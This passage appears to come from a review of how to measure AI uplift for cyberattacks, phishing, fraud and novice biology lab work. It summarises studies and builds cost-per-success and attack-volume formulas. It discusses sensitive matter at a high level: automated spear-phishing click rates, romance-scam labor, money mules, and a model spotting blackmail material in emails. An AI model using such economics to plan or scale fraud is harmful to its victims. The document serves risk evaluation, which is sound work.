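Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) contains both a finding of no uplift and a demonstration of automated phishing. The study tested Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest open model. It is of historical interest now, but it shows how easily a reader can mistake a result about one kind of attack for a result about cyberattacks in general.

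For the hacking test, 62 Meta employees attempted exercises from a commercial training site. Half were offensive security experts, and the rest had technical jobs but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one exercise with a search engine and no chatbot, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3. Wan and colleagues counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

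With Llama 3, novices completed 22 percent more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases and took just under two minutes less. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues note that the test could detect only large effects. If the novices' saving of nine minutes per phase is real, it is large for a one-hour exercise.

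The order of the two hours also makes the result harder to interpret. Everyone used Llama 3 second, after an hour's practice, which would tend to exaggerate uplift. But by then some people were running late for meetings, and some let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have complete output, both of which would hide uplift. Randomly assigning half of the participants to use Llama 3 first would have controlled for the practice effect with little extra effort.

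In the phishing test, Llama 3 did all of the attacker's work. It held conversations with 250 simulated victims, played by another language model, and tried to persuade them to do things like open a malicious attachment. Human graders rated a small sample of the conversations and gave Llama 3 an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help scale up moderately convincing spear-phishing campaigns.

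A person who spent 20 minutes on each of those 250 conversations would need about 83 hours. Automating them could save much of that labor, even if a skilled human would have been more persuasive. This estimate doesn't measure labor per success, because simulated victims may be easier or harder to fool than real ones and no human phisher took part for comparison.

Wan and colleagues nevertheless judged that Llama 3 was unlikely to present a greater phishing risk than models already available to the public. They were comparing it with GPT-4 Turbo and other recent models. If they had compared it with a person using a search engine, the same conversations could have supported a very different conclusion about how much labor it saves an attacker.

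The paper also included a test of unaided hacking. In 85 runs of a simulated ransomware attack, Llama 3 never exploited a vulnerability. Less than two years later, Claude Code solved all of RAND's challenges.

### When completion is closer to the right question

For biological attacks, completion is the natural measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone, without protocols, on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. All materials were safe substitutes. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

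The trial does well on several of the eight questions. The control group could use the ordinary internet, with chatbots and AI-written search summaries blocked. Only four of its 76 members later reported using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, which removed one likely source of refusals. Eight weeks is also a much more realistic time limit than one hour.

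Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the confidence interval is wide, ranging from a three-quarters reduction in the completion rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase.

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

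A labor baseline would not have made the result more informative. People attended 37 sessions on average, or about 148 hours. Dividing each group's hours by its successes gives roughly 2,850 hours per success with AI and 2,250 without. These figures are nearly meaningless because only four or five people in each group succeeded. One more success in the AI group would have lowered its figure to about 2,280.

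The partial results are more informative. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Unlike RAND's speed figures, this timing analysis counts the time spent by people who never succeeded. However, the six days are calendar time, and participants were working on several tasks at once, so the figure can't be converted directly into hours of work saved.

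Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for these people with these models.

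A task can also be too easy to show uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, and people without AI mostly managed the task, which left little room for AI to improve the results. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise picking a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. But such a task can be too hard, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, where hardly anyone could complete the core tasks even with AI.

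Whether a study finds uplift also depends on what it counts as completion. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI and weapons of mass destruction, lists one in which 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. AI access made their answers 4.16 times as accurate. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in Hong and colleagues' trial. Answering questions correctly evidently doesn't guarantee success at lab work.

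The laboratory result is a limited guide to biological attacks. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project, which would all make a real attempt harder. Other features of the trial probably made AI look less useful than it could be. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and people are getting more used to working with AI. The trial tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

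### What each result allows a reader to say

Each of these studies supports a fairly specific statement. The broader claims in the right-hand column may be true, but they need other evidence.

| Study | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | With 2025 chatbots, non-experts generally did not complete significantly more of these attacks within the time limit. | Chatbots saved attackers no labor. |
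| Sperisen and colleagues | By April 2026, an agent could cheaply solve the same challenges for someone with no hacking skills. | Agents do equally well against defended networks. |
| Mai and colleagues | With simple prompting, most responses were refusals or too generic to use directly in a fraud. | A fraudster with AI can run no more scams than one with a search engine. |
| Wan and colleagues | An hour with Llama 3 in 2024 gave no clear advantage over search in hacking exercises. | Llama 3 saved phishers no labor, or current models don't help hackers. |
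| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models did not detectably raise the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. | AI gives novices no help, or gives trained biologists none. |

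## Measuring the labor and cost of a successful attack

To find out whether AI makes an attack cheaper, researchers need to count everything attackers spend, including on attempts that fail, and divide it by the number of successes. RAND's speed figures for hacking couldn't provide this because they covered only the people who finished. For a given type of attack, the calculation is:

**cost per success = (wage × hours per attempt + other costs per attempt) / chance of success**

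Suppose a fraudster whose time is worth $40 an hour spends ten hours on each attempt, and 5 percent of attempts succeed. Each attempt costs $400 and a success takes 20 attempts on average, so the cost per success is $8,000. With AI, an attempt takes half an hour of labor and $5 of AI usage, or $25 in total, and still succeeds 5 percent of the time. Capability uplift is zero, but the cost per success has fallen 16-fold, to $500.

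### From stages to a single figure

Researchers can rarely time a whole attack in one go, so it helps to split the attack into stages and record the human hours for each one, with and without AI. The ten hours and the half hour above might break down like this:

| Stage | Hours per attempt without AI | Hours per attempt with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 6 | 0.1 |
| Writing and answering messages | 3.9 | 0.1 |
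| Checking the AI's work | 0 | 0.2 |
| Moving the money | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | 0.5 |

Moving the money takes two hours, but the fraudster gets that far in only 5 percent of attempts, so it adds an average of 0.1 hours per attempt. In general, a stage's average labor per attempt is the hours it takes multiplied by the share of attempts that reach it.

Researchers then multiply the hours by a wage, using different wages if some stages need a specialist. They add whatever else the attacker pays for, such as AI usage, web domains or stolen data, and divide the total by the chance of success.

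In a trial, researchers should calculate cost per success by dividing a group's total cost by its number of successes, as they would for hours per success. Averaging each person's cost per success doesn't work, because the figure is infinite for anyone who never succeeded. To show the uncertainty, researchers can draw many random samples from the participants, with replacement, and recalculate the group's cost per success for each sample.

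AI can be much worse than a person at an attack and still make it cheaper. If the fraudster's chance of success fell from 5 percent to 1 percent with AI, the cost per success would be $2,500, less than a third of the cost without AI. Uplift measured against a capability baseline would be negative, but AI would remain cheaper unless the chance of success fell below about 0.3 percent.

Moving the money takes two hours per successful fraud, which costs $80 with or without AI. The cost per success therefore couldn't fall below $80, even if AI did everything else for free.

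### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues apply similar reasoning to hacking. They compare their framework to how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains attacks, and they ask how much AI changes the cost of each one.

The researchers first analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown software flaws. They then divided each type into phases, from reconnaissance to carrying out the attacker's final goal.

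Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as phases that used at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the Equifax data breach. Their estimates covered direct expenses and the number of days a typical Google security expert would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues priced this labor at $500,000 a year.

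This definition identifies expensive phases, which aren't necessarily the ones that limit the number of attacks.

On average, weaponization, which includes writing malware, took about 36 percent of the resources, and reconnaissance took 19 percent. If AI reduced the resources needed for weaponization to zero, the total for an average attack would fall by only about a third. Doing the same for reconnaissance as well would cut the total by a little over half. These averages cover very different attacks, so they are only a rough guide, but a 16-fold saving would clearly require AI to take over work in nearly every phase.

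A single attack can also skew the averages. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 when Rodriguez and colleagues left out the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Reporting the cost of each attack separately would be safer.

The third step is to test how much an AI model reduces the cost of each bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long the AI takes compared with a human or existing tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs and whether it can repeat the task on many targets. The first three correspond to the hours, the chance of success and the wage in the cost formula. Expertise affects the wage because an attack that no longer needs a specialist can use cheaper labor.

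Finally, the framework combines the measurements into a "cost differential score", meant to show how much a model could change the economics of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for the score. A simple version would divide the cost per success without AI by the cost per success with it, for each attack in the basket.

Their own test didn't measure hours or dollars. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. That result is from early 2025 and is now out of date. Their conclusion that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale is plausible, but solve rates don't measure how much speed it added.

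### An experiment that measured clicks and minutes

Better data exist for phishing. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people, mostly students and others connected to universities, who had signed up for what they thought was a study of targeted marketing. The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups of about 25.

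The control group received a lightly adapted spam email. The second group received an email written by human phishing experts. For the third group, an AI tool looked up each person online, then wrote and sent a personalized email without human help. The fourth group received emails from the same tool, but the researchers could correct them first. The tool mainly used GPT-4o for research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing, both now old models.

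Twelve percent of the control group clicked the link, compared with 54 percent for both the human experts and the AI alone, and 56 percent for the AI with human corrections. AI clearly did better than ordinary spam. The evidence that it matched the experts is weaker, because the groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what each method costs. They allowed 30 minutes of labor for an expert email, one minute for an AI email and 4.4 minutes for an AI email with corrections. They added one cent per email for web domains, which spammers have to keep replacing, and four cents for AI usage. They used two hourly wages, a US average of $34.55 and a global average of $2.25. Putting their figures into the cost formula, and counting a click as a success, gives the following results:

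| | Human experts | AI alone | AI with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of labor per email | 30 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Click rate | 54.2% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Cost per click at $34.55 an hour | $31.89 | $1.16 | $4.61 |
| Cost per click at $2.25 an hour | $2.09 | $0.16 | $0.38 |

Capability uplift over the experts is about zero, but the cost per click falls 27-fold at the US wage and 13-fold at the global wage. The saving is smaller at the lower wage because the five cents for domains and AI is the same at both wages.

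However, the click rate and the time for human experts don't really describe the same task. The 54 percent click rate is for one email that the experts sent to everyone in their group, while the 30 minutes is closer to the time needed to research and write to one person. (Two of the researchers tried this by hand for four people and took about 34 minutes each.) If the experts spent 30 minutes on one email for 24 people, each copy took 1.25 minutes and a click cost about $1.35 at the US wage, only slightly more than the $1.16 for AI.

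Heiding and colleagues say that a shared email probably wouldn't work on a larger and more varied group, and I expect they are right.

Half an hour per person may be realistic for a varied list of targets. But the experiment didn't include emails that humans wrote for one person at a time, so their click rate is unknown. The 27-fold saving is therefore a rough estimate for individually tailored emails.

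The figures also exclude the labor of turning a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. If this labor takes ten minutes per click whether or not the attacker uses AI, it adds $5.76 at the US wage to the cost per click in both cases. The saving then shrinks from 27-fold to about fivefold.

The cost of a successful attack should, however, include unread emails. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), notes that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, so the click rate among people who read their email may have been higher. That matters for judging how persuasive the emails were, but a phisher has to produce and send every email, including the ones nobody opens.

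### Setup costs

Heiding and colleagues also put the time to build the AI tool at 260 hours, which they priced at $62 an hour, or $16,120. This adds $16.12 to the cost of each email if the attacker sends 1,000, and 16 cents if the attacker sends 100,000.

Researchers should therefore state how many attempts share the setup cost. With the costs in the table, building the tool becomes cheaper than writing emails individually after about 970 emails at the US wage, but only after about 15,400 at the global wage. Heiding and colleagues say that AI beats human experts for groups of around 5,000 people, which is hard to reconcile with their own costs at the global wage.

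They also calculate how many people an attacker must target before phishing with AI becomes more profitable than an ordinary job at the global wage. The number ranges from 2,832 to 45,860, depending on what share of clicks lead to a payment. They had no good data on that share, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale.

The time needed for setup can also change quickly. A phisher who buys a finished tool doesn't need to spend 260 hours building one, and a current coding agent could probably do much of the building. It is better to report setup separately from the labor and cost of each attempt, so that readers can substitute their own setup figure.

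The paper's headline result is that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Ratios of profits are hard to interpret, though, because they become very large when the original profit is close to zero and are meaningless when it is negative. The cost per success has neither problem. In the middle scenario at the global wage, AI raises profit from $1.20 an hour to $98, while at the US wage the human expert loses money.

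### Checking and failed runs

In the phishing figures, the one minute of labor for an AI email is the time spent checking that nothing needed changing. At the US wage, that minute accounts for 92 percent of the email's cost. Leaving it out would cut the cost per click from $1.16 to $0.09 and raise the saving from 27-fold to more than 340-fold.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, shows how to account for checking. Musser models propagandists who need many short social media posts. Without AI, the cost of a post is the hourly wage divided by the number of posts a person writes in an hour. Using job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations, Musser estimated wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. These estimates give an average cost of 44 cents a post.

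With AI, a person reads the model's drafts and throws away the bad ones. This is cheaper when:

**(wage / drafts checked per hour + AI cost per draft) / share of drafts that are usable < wage / posts written per hour**

The left side is the cost formula again, with a usable post counted as a success. AI usage costs so little here that the condition is nearly the same as whether a person gets usable posts faster by checking AI drafts than by writing them. If someone can check six drafts in the time it takes to write one post, AI saves money as long as more than one draft in six is usable.

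Nobody had measured how quickly propagandists check drafts. Based on studies of programmers, Musser assumed that checking is two to ten times as fast as writing, and ran the cost model with 10,000 random combinations of assumptions. On average, AI started to save money once 25 percent of drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12 to 51 percent. A highly reliable language model cut the cost of writing by up to 70 percent. Without any checking, a post would cost about one cent instead of 44 cents.

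The measurement should include as much checking as attackers would do. Volunteers in a study may check more carefully than a criminal who loses almost nothing by sending a bad message. Models have also become much more reliable since 2023, so attackers may now skip checks that were once worthwhile.

Failed runs take time too. If a quarter of drafts are usable, a person has to read four to get one post, and a study that timed only the drafts people kept would miss three-quarters of the checking. Time is also lost when an agent gets stuck or a model refuses to help. Musser included the time lost to bans, assuming that a propagandist needs between half an hour and two hours to get around each one. If 75 percent of drafts were usable, a ban every 25 drafts would cancel the saving from using the model. Bans would be much less of a deterrent if the propagandist could switch to an open model of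 similar quality, which has no operator to ban anyone.

Musser's model covers only the writing, not the fake accounts and distribution. If writing makes up 30 percent of an operation's budget, cutting the cost of writing by 70 percent reduces the total budget by 21 percent.

### Labor inside romance scams

Researchers can also learn which tasks take up the labor by asking people who have done the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, mainly trafficking survivors, but the group also included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

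These operations run romance scams that end in fake cryptocurrency investments. Low-level workers find victims and spend weeks or months winning their trust, mostly through scripted text conversations. Senior staff then take over and persuade the victims to invest. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. The other 13 percent handled the final persuasion, management, money laundering and technology.

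If AI replaced all the low-level workers and the number of successful scams stayed the same, the division would need about 39 people instead of 300, a reduction of almost eightfold. The cost would probably fall by less, since senior staff are likely to be more expensive and the AI would also cost money. The division might not be able to run more scams either. If the senior staff were already busy, extra victims would have to wait for them at the final stage.

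AI hadn't replaced these workers at the time of the interviews. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use AI to chat with several victims at once. But Gressel and colleagues had no reports of AI handling the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labor was still cheaper than AI.

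The researchers also tested whether AI could do this work. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent agreed to the AI's request and 18 percent to the human's.

If that difference carried over to real scams, it would cut the cost per success by about 60 percent without saving any labor. That is doubtful because installing an app is very different from handing over one's savings, the human partners had only six hours of training, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. The experiment does suggest that AI can handle a week of friendly conversation at least as well as a briefly trained person.

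### Which wage to use

The insiders' comment about cost shows that whether AI makes an attack cheaper depends on the wage. In the fraud example at the start of this section, AI costs $5 per attempt and saves 9.5 hours of labor, which would cost $380 at $40 an hour. But if an hour of labor costs the attacker less than about 53 cents, AI makes the fraud more expensive, even though it still cuts the hours 20-fold.

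Forced labor still costs money for the people who exploit it. Gressel and colleagues describe operations that recruit, train, house and feed their workers, and managers who arrange protection from local authorities. A cost estimate should include all of this, even if the workers receive nothing. For someone free to choose between phishing and a regular job, the wage they could earn elsewhere is a better measure of the cost of their labor.

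Because these figures are uncertain, researchers should report hours as well as dollars and show results for several wages. Costs also change over time, since police raids can make forced labor more expensive and the price of using AI can fall. If a study reports hours, readers can update the cost without repeating the experiment.

### Elapsed time is not labor

An AI agent might work on a task for 50 minutes while its user spends five minutes giving instructions and checking the result. A study that records only start and finish times would count all 50 minutes as labor, ten times the actual amount. The error is even larger for a romance scam, which can last for months but take only a few minutes of a worker's day.

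Researchers should record the time people spend reading, typing and making decisions. Waiting counts as labor only if the person can't do anything else in the meantime. A test with several targets at once would show whether people can use the time they spend waiting.

Elapsed time is still worth recording separately. Someone exploiting a newly announced software flaw has to finish before the victim installs the fix, so a faster attack may succeed more often even if it takes just as much labor.

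## Estimating how many more attacks cheaper labor allows

In the fraud example, AI cut the cost of a successful attack 16-fold, from $8,000 to $500. The number of frauds may not rise 16-fold, because something other than labor may limit it. But the lower cost may also make it profitable to attack victims who would have yielded too little before.

### What the same budget buys

Suppose the fraudster spends $40,000 a year on fraud, including the value of their own time. Without AI, that budget covers 100 attempts, of which five succeed on average. With AI, it covers 1,600, of which 80 succeed on average. If the budget is the only limit, the volume uplift is 16, the same factor by which the cost per attempt falls.

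Now suppose the fraudster can launder the money from only 20 frauds a year. This limit makes no difference without AI, since only five frauds succeed. With AI, laundering rather than labor limits the fraudster, who reaches 20 successes after about 400 attempts and $10,000 of spending. Successes therefore rise fourfold instead of 16-fold.

In general:

**successes per year = budget / cost per success, or the most that any other step can handle, whichever is smaller**

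Costs that AI can't reduce limit the saving. Suppose each attempt requires $100 of stolen company data, with or without AI. An attempt then costs $500 without AI and $125 with it, so the cost per success falls from $10,000 to $2,500. The saving is now fourfold instead of 16-fold, and even if AI did all the work for free, it would be only fivefold.

| What limits the fraudster | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Increase |
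|---|---|---|---|
| Only the $40,000 budget | 5 | 80 | 16-fold |
| The budget, and laundering for 20 frauds | 5 | 20 | Fourfold |
| The budget, with $100 of data per attempt | 4 | 16 | Fourfold |
| The budget, and laundering for 5 frauds | 5 | 5 | None |

In the last row, the fraudster was already at the laundering limit. AI saves this person $37,500 a year but causes no additional fraud.

Attackers can sometimes loosen a bottleneck, though. In the second row, the fraudster has $30,000 left over and a good reason to spend it on more laundering. If every fraud beyond the 20th needed $1,500 in extra laundering fees, each extra fraud would cost $2,000 in total, and the leftover money would pay for 15 of them. Successes would then rise sevenfold. So a limit that analysts observe today is a better guide to the first few months after a model's release than to the following years.

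### Why laundering is a realistic limit

Stealing a bank password is much easier than getting away with the money. US rules entitle consumers to full reimbursement when someone uses a stolen password to take their money, and banks can generally reverse a transfer that the customer disputes. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* concludes that emptying accounts is extremely hard and that passwords aren't the bottleneck.

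Thieves get around this with mules, who are often unwitting accomplices. A mule receives the stolen money and passes it on in a form that nobody can trace or reverse. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule bears the loss. According to *Phishing and Money Mules*, the bottleneck in online fraud appears to be recruiting mules rather than stealing credentials. A thief who has 1,000 stolen passwords but only enough mules to use 20 of them gains nothing from an AI that steals another 1,000.

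This argument is older than today's AI models and concerns US bank customers. A company that pays a fake invoice sends the money itself, so it may not have the same protection. Cryptocurrency can also loosen the limit. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives Bitcoin as an example of a technology that changed the economics of malware by making illicit payments easier. Recruiting mules involves writing to strangers and winning their trust, so AI might save labor there too.

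### Victims who become worth attacking

If AI cuts the cost of each successful fraud from $8,000 to $500, a fraud that brings in $5,000 goes from losing $3,000 to making $4,500. All victims worth between $500 and $8,000 to the fraudster become profitable. This entry effect can make the increase in attacks larger than an estimate that assumes a fixed budget, because a profitable crime can attract more money and people.

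The size of the effect depends on how many such victims there are. Suppose the number of companies with a given sum to steal halves each time the sum doubles. Then 16 times as many companies are worth attacking when an attack costs $500 as when it costs $8,000. If the number falls by only 30 percent with each doubling, about four times as many are worth attacking.

New victims usually have less to lose, so harm rises more slowly than the number of attacks. If the fraudster used to take $10,000 from each of five companies a year, and now also takes $1,000 from each of 75 smaller ones, successful frauds have risen 16-fold, but the total stolen has risen only 2.5-fold, from $50,000 to $125,000.

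Saving labor can also attract new fraudsters. Without AI, a $10,000 fraud takes 200 hours of work per success, which comes to $50 an hour. With AI, it takes ten hours and $100 of AI usage, which comes to $990 an hour. Many people who would turn down $50 an hour might accept $990. But the newcomers would soon reduce each other's earnings because, as Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out, independent attackers compete for the same victims.

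The entry effect follows from an older theory about why so few people get hacked. Nearly two billion people used the internet when Herley (2010) wrote *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Many neglected even basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. Herley's explanation starts with the difference between scalable and targeted attacks.

A scalable attack costs about the same however many people it reaches. Once a phisher has the infrastructure, sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's paper. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people and has to earn far more from each.

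For example, suppose a mass phisher spends $1,000 on a million emails and takes in $5,000, or half a cent per email. A targeted attacker who spends $20 researching each person can reach only 50 people for the same $1,000, and must take an average of $100 from each to do as well. Few people are worth that much effort, so the targeted attacker does best by ignoring nearly everyone else. Herley points out that fewer than 2 percent of people in the US have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull up the average.

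If AI cuts the cost of research 16-fold, to $1.25 a person, the same $1,000 pays for research on 800 people, and the attacker needs only $6.25 from each. Herley's theory still holds, but many more people are worth attacking at that price.

The number of attacks can also jump abruptly as labor gets cheaper. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a thief who could get into an occasional bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose that a name opens one account in 10,000 and each opened account yields $1,000, so each name is worth ten cents. Five minutes of labor to find one, at $40 an hour, costs $3.33. A 16-fold saving lowers this to 21 cents, which is still more than the name is worth, so there are still no attacks. If the cost falls to nine cents, attacking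 all million people becomes profitable.

*Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues more generally that many technically possible attacks are economically infeasible. This helped defenders as long as labor stayed expensive. Past attack counts can be a poor guide to volume uplift because they omit attacks that nobody has yet found worthwhile.

### Software with only a few users

Hackers face the same arithmetic when they choose which software to attack. Carlini and colleagues express it in a simple equation:

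**value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack**

Much of the last term doesn't depend on how many people use the software. A hacker has to take a program apart and understand it whether it has a thousand users or a million. Programs with few users tend to be easier to break, but attacking one with 10,000 users still costs more than a thousandth as much as attacking one with 10 million. Hackers therefore concentrate on popular software. If an attack costs $1,000 to develop and earns an average of 25 cents per user, it is profitable only when the program has more than 4,000 users. If the cost falls 16-fold, to $62.50, the threshold falls to 250 users.

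To see how close AI was to changing this, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 19 were vulnerable, three of them severely. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 per vulnerable extension and $90 per severely vulnerable one, not counting the labor of checking.

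Carlini and colleagues judged that attacks like this weren't yet profitable. They noted that companies with millions of users pay outside researchers an average bounty of only $501 for reporting this type of flaw. If a flaw's value is proportional to the number of users, one worth $501 at a million users is worth about 50 cents at a thousand. Finding a severe flaw would have to become about 180 times cheaper for an attacker to break even. A bounty is only a rough guide to what a criminal could earn, but the gap was clearly large.

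It probably won't stay large. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini was over 100 times cheaper at launch than the original GPT-4 and better at picking passwords out of emails. Models have also become much better at finding flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a 2026 system whose AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Small projects often have nobody looking after security. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

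AI can also increase the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers usually make the same threat to every victim because tailoring it to each person would take too much labor. In another of Carlini and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron and correctly worked out that one was having an affair, which a blackmailer could exploit. Processing the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars, or $20 per person if the total were $3,000. That is too much for an attack on millions of people but much less than paying someone to read the thousands of emails in a typical employee's file.

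### Was writing the bottleneck in phishing?

If cheaper writing led to many more attacks, phishing should have surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a surge and didn't find one.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. Its counts then stayed roughly level into 2024. Losing a source of free domains seems to have reduced phishing sharply, but AI that could write emails almost for free had no visible effect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing emails is probably not the bottleneck.

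Lukošiūtė and Swanda add that people could already write phishing emails, so AI-written ones aren't a new kind of attack. AI-written emails also don't let many new people into phishing, because a phisher still needs infrastructure and expertise. Scammers may not even want better writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2012 argument by Herley that some scammers deliberately send emails that are easy to recognize as scams, so that only the most gullible people reply.

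For mass phishing, the conclusion is very plausible, and the cost formula supports it. If someone spends two hours at $40 an hour writing an email that goes to a million people, the writing costs less than a hundredth of a cent per email, so making the writing free saves almost nothing.

The counts are weaker evidence than they appear, however. Freenom closed only a few months after ChatGPT's release, so its closure could have hidden an increase caused by AI. A count of attacks also doesn't show whether more of them succeeded. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that the reason for the trend is unclear and that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI. Testing whether adoption was slow requires counts from 2025 onward.

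Their argument also applies to some kinds of automation much better than others:

| Work that AI takes over | Does the argument apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one email for a mass mailing | Yes | The labor per email was already close to zero. |
| Writing a different email to each person | Partly | The saving is real, but the attacker still needs domains and a way past spam filters. |
| Researching victims | No | This takes labor for each victim, which is why most people never face a targeted attack. |
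| Holding long conversations | No | In a romance scam, this can be most of the work. |
| Breaking into computer systems | No | Phishing counts say little about how much labor an intrusion takes. |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that automating victim research and long scam conversations could let attackers target many people in parallel. They also list lower costs and the ability to scale up among the main reasons attackers adopt a technology. They mainly object to researchers who measure how well a model writes and assume that better writing means more crime.

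Automating conversations could make good writing matter after all. Suppose a convincing email draws 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will pay, while an obvious scam draws 50 replies, eight of them from people who will pay. If each reply leads to five hours of conversation by someone who costs $10 an hour, the convincing email's two additional victims cost an extra $47,500, so the obvious scam is the better choice. If AI can hold each conversation for $1, those two victims cost only $950 more, and the convincing email is worth sending as long as each of them pays more than $475.

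### Asking experts how volume will change

Instead of calculating volume from costs, researchers can ask experts to estimate it. Murray and colleagues took this approach in the nine cyberattack models they published in December 2025. Their formula covers both new attackers and extra attempts by existing ones:

**volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts per attacker with AI) / (attackers without AI × attempts per attacker without AI)**

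If AI increased the number of fraudsters from 100 to 150 and the number of attempts each makes per year from 10 to 12, total yearly attempts would rise from 1,000 to 1,800, a volume uplift of 1.8.

Murray and colleagues started from historical estimates of each quantity without AI, then recruited nine security experts to estimate the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert considered hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two standard tests of AI models. For each task, they estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and how often each would attack, if attackers had an AI that could solve the task. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts revised their estimates after discussing their reasons together. A simulation then combined the estimates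 by drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges.

For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stood in for the experts.

These estimates are based on which hacking tasks an AI can solve, without measurements of how many hours it saves. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, says that the approach emphasizes the likelihood of each step more than its cost. Measurements of labor and cost per success would give experts more direct evidence for estimating how often people will attack.

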